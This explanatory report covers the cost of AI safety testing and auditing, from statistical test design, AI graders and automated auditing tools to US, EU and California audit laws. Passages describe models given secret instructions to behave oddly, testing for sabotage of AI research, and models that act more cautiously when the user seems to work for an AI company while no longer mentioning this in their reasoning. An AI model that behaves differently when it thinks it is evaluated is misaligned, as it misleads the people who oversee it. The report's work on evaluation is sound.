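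What a clean test record shows about an agent also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an evaluator tests each step ten times and the agent fails all 40 tries. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, this record supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempted steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only ten attempted steps.

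### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how far consistency falls short of average accuracy. The team wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and collected six answers to each question from each of 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The consistency score was the chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, four to each question in a group. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models also grew on this score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

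The results help a tester decide between repeating questions and writing new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if its answers were independent draws, it would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It actually scored 92.4%, because its errors fell mostly on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Money spent repeating questions to that model is therefore nearly wasted. Across all 18 models, though, about half the shortfall came from answers that varied between tries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such variation in safety tests too. With 100 repeats of each prompt, about 5.5% of responses failed even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

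Rewording the questions revealed many failures that a single wording would have missed. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four questions, it usually failed just one and answered the other three correctly every time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores are not everyday failure rates. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly.

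### Getting more from each trial

Some questions tell a tester much more than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a safe answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

and the information from asking the question is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). A question that a model has an even chance of passing is worth about 25 times as much as an equally discriminating one that it passes 99% of the time. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each answer and then picks the most informative question left.

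*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive question selection on eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the whole test. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of 80% to 99.9%, with model rankings that still correlated above 0.90 with the originals. In the best case, six questions replaced 5,694. Random selection was just as good on one of the six benchmarks in that study and reached a correlation of 0.90 with fewer questions on another, so a tester should try it before paying for a more sophisticated method.

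The main expense is calibrating the questions, which requires many models' answers to the full test. Calibrating on 100 models costs as much as running 100 full tests, so the short version saves money only after it has replaced slightly more than 100 full tests, unless somebody has already published the answers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, adds that adaptive tests take longer to run, because each round can start only after the previous one ends, and are harder to reproduce, because each model gets different questions.

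A short test also only estimates the score that the long test would have given. Ten answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, so the hospital could use a ten-question test to shortlist assistants but not to rule out the heart attack error. These methods also drop questions that every model passes, because they don't help rank the models, but a rare failure may occur on those questions.

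Rare failures need a different method, importance sampling, which makes a failure more likely during testing and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and testers alter a copy so that it gives the same answer once in 100. In 10,000 tries, the copy produces about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the original is a thousand times less likely to give it, so the estimated rate is 0.1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Testers would need about 10 million tries to see 100 such answers from the original.

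Measured savings are smaller than in that example. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates from 1,000 samples where direct sampling used 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered copy by pausing half-written answers and using more of the budget on those that seem to be heading towards a failure. It identifies them from signals inside the model, so an outsider needs more access than an ordinary customer has. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the effort may be worthwhile because, with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Its method estimates how often a given prompt leads to failure, so somebody still has to think of the prompts to test, such as one from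 a patient who calls a heart attack heartburn.

Stopping early saves the most trials when the product is bad. Suppose the hospital plans 2,000 trials and will reject an assistant that misses more than 1% of emergencies. If the assistant misses five of the first 50, the hospital can stop, because an assistant at the 1% limit would do that badly less than once in 5,000 such tests. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers a statistical rule for deciding when to stop during a run, and the rule does not need calibrated questions. The tester has to fix the rule in advance, since anyone who checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good will overstate it. Early stopping does not reduce the 30,000 trials needed for a clean record, because the hospital has to complete them all.

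Published transcripts let a second tester look for a new fault without paying to run the model again. Readers can also use them to answer questions that a summary leaves open. Kaur cites an Anthropic report on Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts led to at least one harmful response. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, so the number of harmful responses could have been anywhere from four to 20 out of 1,640. Anyone with the transcripts could have counted them. But transcripts only show how one version of a model behaved, and some are too dangerous to publish.

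### Tests that AI models write, run and grade

AI can also lower the price of each trial. Anthropic has released two free tools for this. Petri, released in October 2025, searches widely for worrying behaviour. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. In the first test of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models and passed the most worrying transcripts to people.

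Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. For the triage assistant, a researcher might choose "lowers the urgency when the patient apologises for making a fuss". One model interprets the description and writes scenarios, another acts them out with the tested model, and a third scores each conversation from 1 to 10. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) produced tests of four behaviours on 16 models in a few days. With 300 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model, that makes 19,200 conversations, which would take a person 3,200 hours to read at ten minutes each.

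Gupta and colleagues compared the model grading with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the next best had 0.75. They also gave ten models secret instructions to behave oddly, and Bloom distinguished nine from the unaltered versions. The tenth was told to promote itself, but the unaltered model did so about as often.

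Results depended on which model ran the conversations. The measured gap between the normal model and one altered to be unnaturally enthusiastic was about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran them, but only one point when GPT-5 did. A weak tester can therefore make a product look safe, so a buyer comparing two products should require the same testing model and settings for both.

### What AI graders miss

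The rule of three has to be adjusted when the grader misses some failures. If it detects only a fraction *g* of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean trials is about 3/(*gn*). With a *g* of 80%, the hospital needs 37,500 trials instead of 30,000, which adds only $750 at ten cents each. But if the grader shares a blind spot with the assistant, *g* is zero for that kind of failure, and no number of trials will reveal it. For example, if both models take "heartburn" literally, the grader will pass the assistant's answer that the patient can go home.

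Models share blind spots often enough to worry about. In one group of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Kelly and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their AI grader the correct answers. When a model from another company checked the responses marked wrong, it judged only 3% to be possibly right. It did not check the responses marked correct, so the audit doesn't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted. Open-ended behaviour is harder to judge because there is no answer key.

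False alarms create work for people. Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 trials and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In 30,000 trials, the grader will flag about three real failures and 300 good answers. Having a physician review the flagged cases at $20 each costs about $6,000, twice as much as running the trials. This is still only 1% of the $600,000 it would cost to have physicians mark every answer.

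People also have to check the transcripts the grader did not flag, and random spot checks are a poor way to do it. Reading 300 unflagged transcripts without finding a failure rules out only failure rates above 1 in 100. Planting known failures costs less. If physicians write 60 transcripts with serious errors and the grader flags every one, its miss rate for such errors is below 5% by the rule of three. The 40 transcripts used to check Bloom's graders were a useful start, but a correlation across 40 mixed transcripts cannot show how often a grader misses a rare, serious failure.

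The tested model may also behave differently with an artificial user. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes research in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce varied the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same. Models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, which makes the change harder to spot. Anthropic has added an option to Petri that uses a product's real instructions and surrounding software, which should make tests harder for models to recognise.

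### What governments can fund and require

Publicly funded open tools have already been used outside the agency that paid for them. The UK institute funded its testing software, Inspect, and Anthropic built Petri on it, as The Decoder reported. The institute then used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Governments could fund maintenance of such tools, which few users have a reason to pay for alone, as well as calibrated question banks and sets of planted failures. A set of 60 triage errors would take a good deal of physicians' time at one hospital, but every hospital and vendor could use it. The agency would have to keep some of the errors private so that vendors could not tune their graders to them.

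Evaluators also need computing power. OpenAI supplied the credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, and an evaluator that relies on such gifts may hesitate to displease the donor. Public credits would remove that pressure, but they would shift the cost to taxpayers without lowering it unless the government negotiated a discount or attached conditions that prevent repeated work. A sensible condition would be to require recipients to publish their transcripts, except dangerous ones, in a format that others can analyse.

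At ten cents a trial, a $3 million fund could pay for a thousand tests of 30,000 trials each, or ten tests of 3 million. The smaller tests would suit ordinary products such as triage assistants, and the larger ones would suit the few systems whose rare failures could harm very many people. A programme that offered only computing credits would mainly help organisations that already have physicians and engineers to decide what to test.

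Rules on evidence would cost governments the least. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. A regulator could accept an automated result with no failures as evidence only if the report gave both counts, defined a trial, listed the repeats and related versions of each question, and stated the highest failure rate compatible with the result. It could also ask for the grader's score on planted failures and for a second grader from a different developer, though both graders may still miss the same failures.

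Rules can treat failures and clean results from automated tests differently. A physician can confirm a reported failure by reading one transcript and running the case again, so a regulator can safely act on failures that an automated test finds. The reliability of a clean result depends on the choice of scenarios, the skill of the testing model and the accuracy of the grader. A regulator might accept a clean result alone for low-risk products, but for a triage assistant the regulator could also require physicians to review a sample of real cases after release.

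## Mandatory audits

Even under good rules on evidence, the developer decides what to test. A mandatory audit requires the developer to let an outsider examine the product or the company, pay for the work and usually publish a finding.

### Who saves and who pays

In the earlier example, ten hospitals each spent $80,000 a year checking four versions of the triage assistant, for a total of $800,000. Suppose a law requires the vendor to buy a $200,000 audit every year, and each hospital then spends $15,000 reading the report and trying the assistant on its own patients. The total falls to $350,000. If the vendor passes the whole audit fee on to the hospitals, each pays $20,000 more for the software and still saves $45,000.

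The saving depends on how many customers would otherwise have done their own checks. If three hospitals would have, the duty costs $245,000 and replaces only $240,000 of checking. A hospital that never checked will also pay more, although it gets evidence that it lacked. A regulator saves money because it can read the reports and investigate the vendors with bad ones instead of testing every product. The duty also stops vendors with something to hide from staying silent.

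### Whether a mandate makes each audit cheaper

Mandates might also lower the price of an audit, because steady demand lets auditors spread their fixed costs, a common scope lets them reuse their tools, and practice makes them faster. For example, a hypothetical firm that spends $2 million a year on secure rooms, software and permanent staff, plus $200,000 on each audit, would have an average cost of $700,000 per audit if it did four a year and $300,000 if it did twenty.

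There are too few frontier developers to provide that much work. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four companies that a proposed federal audit duty would cover. If two audit firms split four audits a year, each audit would cost $1.2 million in this example. A mandate covering hundreds of triage vendors would create much more demand, but each vendor has less money than a frontier developer.

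A legal duty can also push prices up, because companies must buy an audit even when quotes are high. The best cost figures come from American accounting. Since 2004, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required larger listed companies to have an outside auditor examine their internal controls over financial reporting. In 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff reported that the average yearly cost of complying had fallen by 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, after reforms in 2007. Some of the saving came from auditors doing less work, because the reforms let them concentrate on the riskiest controls. Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from the audit requirement in 2010.

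Mandatory audits can cause delays when auditors are scarce, as happened with medical devices in the EU. Stricter rules required makers to get new certificates from a small number of approved bodies, which could not keep up, and in 2023 the EU pushed the deadlines back to the end of 2027 or 2028. A mandate for AI audits is therefore more likely to raise their price in the first years. Over several years, it could plausibly make them cheaper, provided that many companies need similar audits and enough people can do them.

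### What three audits of the same product would miss

Suppose the triage vendor's safety plan lets it release an update only if the update misses fewer than 1% of emergencies in a test on 2,000 old cases and a named manager approves the release. The June update misses 0.8%, and the manager approves it. But all 2,000 cases are in English, and the update misses 6% of emergencies among patients who speak Spanish. The manager is also the head of sales, whose bonus depends on the release date.

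An audit of compliance with the plan would find nothing wrong, because the vendor followed both rules. An audit of internal controls, the procedures and responsibilities meant to catch mistakes, would find the conflict of interest but probably miss the problem with Spanish, since the auditors would read records and interview staff without running the assistant. An audit of the assistant itself could find the 6% error rate if the auditors thought to test in Spanish. It would not show who approved the update, so the hospital would have no warning that the head of sales will also approve the next one.

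Outside checks of frontier developers have so far focused on models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluations of dangerous capabilities and information security certificates, but finds little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

They also compare the costs. Audits of a model's behaviour need scarce specialists and repeated tests, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as new attacks appear. Audits of governance cost least and stay valid longest, because a company rarely changes who may stop a release. Audits of the safeguards around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, fall in between. But governance audits also reveal least about how the product treats a patient, and a law that requires only "an audit" gives companies a reason to choose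 them.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit's depth matters as much as its subject. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor saw and how far it had to trust the company. The levels do not grade safety, so an audit at a high level can still find serious problems.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | Confidence it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
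| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company about particular systems | A few weeks to a few months | As much as the best current practice gives, provided the company was candid |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | Several months at least | More, because findings depend less on the company's own statements |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and procedures, with few assumptions taken for granted | Continuing work, priced by the year | High, but nobody can yet do it |
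| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company | Continuing work, priced by the year | Rules out deception large enough to matter, but nobody can yet do it |

Auditors' access can include a model's internal workings, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. Auditors might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced developers.

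Stating the level would help buyers compare prices, because even a cheap AAL-1 audit is poor value for a buyer who mainly worries that the developer is hiding something.

### The Illinois duty from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 to 0, and its Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

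Large frontier developers, which also have the heavier disclosure duties, must each hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors, unlike accountants, have few such standards, so this requirement does little to create the common scope that might lower prices.

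The developer must give the auditor all the materials it needs, and the auditor must respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules. In its report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the safety framework have enough authority.

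Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe it as an audit of compliance with all the Act's obligations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor could apparently give a good report to a developer that had failed to report a serious incident on time. The duty doesn't clearly require the auditor to test a model on either reading.

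Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. Officials may therefore know little more than the public, in which case the audit saves them less investigative work.

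Skipping the audit carries the same fines as other violations of the Act, up to $1 million for a first violation. An AAL-2 audit would probably cost at least that much, so a company that cared only about money could find it cheaper to pay the first fine, though it would still have to explain to its customers why it had no audit report.

### Two federal proposals

In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would make large frontier developers hire independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are outside assessors licensed by the federal government. Tech Times reported that the audits would take place twice a year and that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic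 Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

Obernolte and Trahan then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. A co-sponsor pressed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no step after the bill's referral to two House committees.

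The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two separate duties. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit, similar to the Illinois audit, of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need an IVO to continuously judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

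The IVO would report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, and the developer could not ask for changes beforehand. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the plan is good enough. If the IVO concluded that new evidence undermined an earlier finding, it would have to report that within seven days. It would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Officials could see the full report on request.

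An IVO could still find it hard to reach a verdict. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two assessors agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits, that the worst accident would kill 100,000 people, and that a life should be valued at $10 million. If one puts the chance of the accident at 0.1% and the other at 10%, their expected losses are $1 billion and $100 billion, so the first would pass the model and the second would fail it. No current test could settle which estimate is right.

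Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Skipping an audit for a year could cost up to $365 million, far more than any audit. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of this clause's targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin if Congress passed the bill before 2028.

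OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) described this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI is large enough to afford the audits and would benefit from one federal rule instead of several state ones, but its support still makes it harder for other developers to call the requirement unworkable.

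### European conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on sale. The Act classes emergency triage as high-risk. For most high-risk uses, the maker does the assessment itself. The vendor of a triage system would check its quality management, design process and technical documentation against the Act, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. Authorities could inspect the documents later, but no outsider would have to review them before the system went on sale.

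The main exceptions are some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products that other EU laws already require an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check. If the assistant also counts as a medical device, its maker may need a notified body. Self-assessment is much cheaper for vendors and requires them to organise their evidence, but a hospital that sees the CE mark may still be relying only on the vendor's own assessment.

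The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | What the examiner judges | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | Yearly |
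| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Large frontier developers | Details left to a licensed IVO's audit | Every six months, according to Tech Times |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and internal controls | Yearly |
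| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Same bill | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether safeguards are adequate | Continuously, with reports at least every six months |
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Makers of high-risk systems | Whether the product meets the Act, usually in the maker's own judgement | Before sale and after substantial changes |

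### What happened in New York City

New York City began enforcing an AI audit requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low ratio and keep using the tool.

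For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether that describes their hiring, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules. Posting a report could also be risky, because a low impact ratio might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

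The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the department enforcing the law had relied on complaints and received only two. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls.

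Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counting separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 100 days could owe $149,000. But if the chance of being caught were 1%, the expected fine would be $1,490, far less than the cost of a $20,000 audit. Raising the fine tenfold would increase the expected fine to $14,900, which is still less than the audit, whereas raising the chance of detection to 20% would increase it to $29,800.

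Illinois will probably avoid part of this problem because large frontier developers must register with the state and pay a fee, so officials will know who must be audited. An audit requirement for thousands of triage vendors, or for the hospitals that use their products, would be more like New York City's. It would need a register, a clear test of who is covered, and someone to check that the reports exist.

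### Objections and replies

Audits can become box-ticking when auditors only check whether a company followed its own plan. A plan that promises only "appropriate testing" gives them little to check, so a careful vendor with a precise plan is more likely to get a bad report than a competitor with a vague one. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for the plans, which the FRONTIER Act would require within 180 days of becoming law. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company prefers, but this only helps if good measures exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend.

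The shortage of auditors is harder to address. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract to specialists and give very large developers a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licenses one with capacity to take the work. This deadline avoids imposing a duty that nobody can fulfil, but slow licensing or a lack of applicants could postpone the assessments for years. How governments license auditors, and who pays them, affects both their number and their independence.

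Developers also worry about slower releases. Neither the Illinois audit nor the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act would have to end before a developer could release a model, so the direct delay should be small. But this means much of each audit would cover models already released. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, which means three or more releases between annual audits. Requiring an audit before each release would protect users sooner, but a three-month audit would take up most of the 110 days between releases.

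Size thresholds protect small firms from the American duties. A $300,000 audit is 0.06% of $500 million in revenue but 15% of the revenue of a triage vendor that takes in $2 million a year. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending, so it could cover a well-funded start-up that has few sales but trains very powerful models. Most vendors of ordinary software fall below the thresholds, so the hospital can't rely on these duties to get their products audited. It may benefit indirectly if the developer of the underlying model publishes a useful report, although DLA Piper considers the effect on such vendors and their customers uncertain.

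### Internal audit as a cheaper complement

A company can also employ its own auditors. Internal auditors examine the company's controls but report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. The profession dates from the 1930s and is standard in listed companies and banks. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit for frontier developers, with a chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are already expected to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks properly.

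Internal auditors can look at sensitive material without sending it outside the company, and they know which records exist and who keeps them. They are also there all year. They could review a vendor's release approvals every quarter and notice in July that the head of sales had approved the June update, whereas outside auditors who come once a year might not find out until the following spring.

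Internal auditors' work can make an outside audit cheaper if the outside auditor can rely on it. Suppose an outside audit costs $500,000, including $300,000 for gathering and testing records. If internal auditors have already done that part and the outside auditor repeats only a fifth of it as a check, the cost falls to $260,000. The $240,000 saved would pay for perhaps one experienced specialist, so a company is unlikely to save money overall, but it would get more frequent checks for about the same total cost.

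Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, and a board may keep their reports to itself. A hospital therefore cannot treat their findings as verification until an outsider has tested some of them. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins. An internal team could do that in 2027, which would give the company time to fix problems before anyone has to publish a report.

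## Who may audit and who pays the auditor

A hospital that receives an audit report on the triage assistant has to decide whether to believe it. The auditor may not know how to test a language model, or may want more work from the vendor next year. If each hospital investigates the auditor separately, they repeat each other's work, just as they did when each checked the product.

Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or laboratory is competent and independent. It lets one body check auditors on behalf of all their customers. Suppose a hospital would spend $6,000 checking its auditor's staff, methods and finances, while an accrediting body would spend $100,000 checking each auditor thoroughly. If 400 hospitals rely on five auditors, the hospitals' own checks would cost $2.4 million in total, while accrediting all five auditors would cost $500,000. If only ten hospitals rely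 on them, the hospitals' checks would total just $60,000, so accreditation would cost more than it saves.

The saving also depends on what the accrediting body examines. Bodies that accredit medical and chemical laboratories often use proficiency tests, in which every laboratory analyses the same sample. An accrediting body for AI auditors could give each applicant a copy of the triage assistant with ten planted faults and count how many the applicant finds. Hospitals would learn more from that number than from a list of the auditor's qualifications. However, a strict test could worsen the shortage of auditors.

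### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a scheme for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an IVO. It sets no date for the first designation, so a buyer may have to wait past that deadline to hire a designated IVO.

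The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable measurements, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the company it assesses. Applicants must also disclose the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

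Hiring an IVO is voluntary. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on its findings, so a hospital reading these reports will learn about the auditor but not about the triage assistant. Under the law, the agency should also avoid duplicated work, and courts may consider an audit without treating it as conclusive.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a laboratory that only measures how often the triage assistant misses emergencies would apparently not have to register.

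Registered auditors must state in each report what they could not examine. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Their staff may not seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them start negotiating as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

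Registration is a weaker check than accreditation because applicants submit documents but take no test. The law requires an audit team to have the necessary skills, but the agency may discover that an auditor is incompetent only when somebody complains.

Running the register would also cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the agency's estimate for the July 2025 version of the bill, reported in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of administering the law. If fees covered the full estimate, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. A small firm could not afford the fee with only 50 auditors, so the state may have to subsidise the register until the profession grows.

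Growth in AI auditing depends on demand, and California had not yet required any company to buy an independent AI audit when the Assembly's privacy committee reviewed SB 813 in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements during the legislative process, and quotes trade associations that called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle to audit duties was the lack of rules on who may audit, so California has regulated the auditors first. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees this as a first step towards more required or expected audits.

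### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 has changed greatly since its first version, in which private bodies would certify AI products and a certificate would protect companies from almost all claims for injury or property damage.

| Version | Who approves the assessors | What the assessors do | What a company gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certify that developers take "heightened care" | Immunity, except for intentional misconduct |
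| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general, with rules on conflicts of interest | Certify particular models and applications | A presumption of due care, which evidence can overturn |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models and applications | Nothing specific |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission | Check products against an "advanced safety standard" | Nothing specific |
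| Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks with methods they propose | An audit counts as relevant evidence |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticised the bill's immunity from lawsuits. It gives the example of a company that notices safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers might compete for customers by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers.

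A group of academics and civil society experts supported California's SB 813, arguing that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that companies didn't need immunity because they could already tell a court that they had followed good standards. Fathom compared the proposed assessors to the private body that sets American accounting standards, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade group, objected in the same document that the scheme lacked clear incentives and could diverge from international standards.

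The commission was also dropped, after the California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care and transport. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance still opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime, while OpenAI supported them.

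Dropping the immunity removed the worst incentive, which was to choose a lenient assessor. Under the first version, a lenient assessor's certificate would have protected a company as well as a strict assessor's, and probably at a lower price. Under the final law, a certificate's value depends mainly on what buyers think of the assessor. But a developer whose customers don't ask for an assessment now has little reason to pay for one.

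### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Cost | Conflict of interest | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The full fee, which it may pass on to customers | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again | Audits of company accounts |
| The industry, through a compulsory levy | The fee plus the cost of collection, shared among all developers | The body that spends the levy may grow close to the industry | Fees from drug makers for reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
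| Companies, through a pooled fund | The fee plus the cost of running the fund | Large contributors may steer the fund or threaten to leave | Factory inspections under the Bangladesh Accord |
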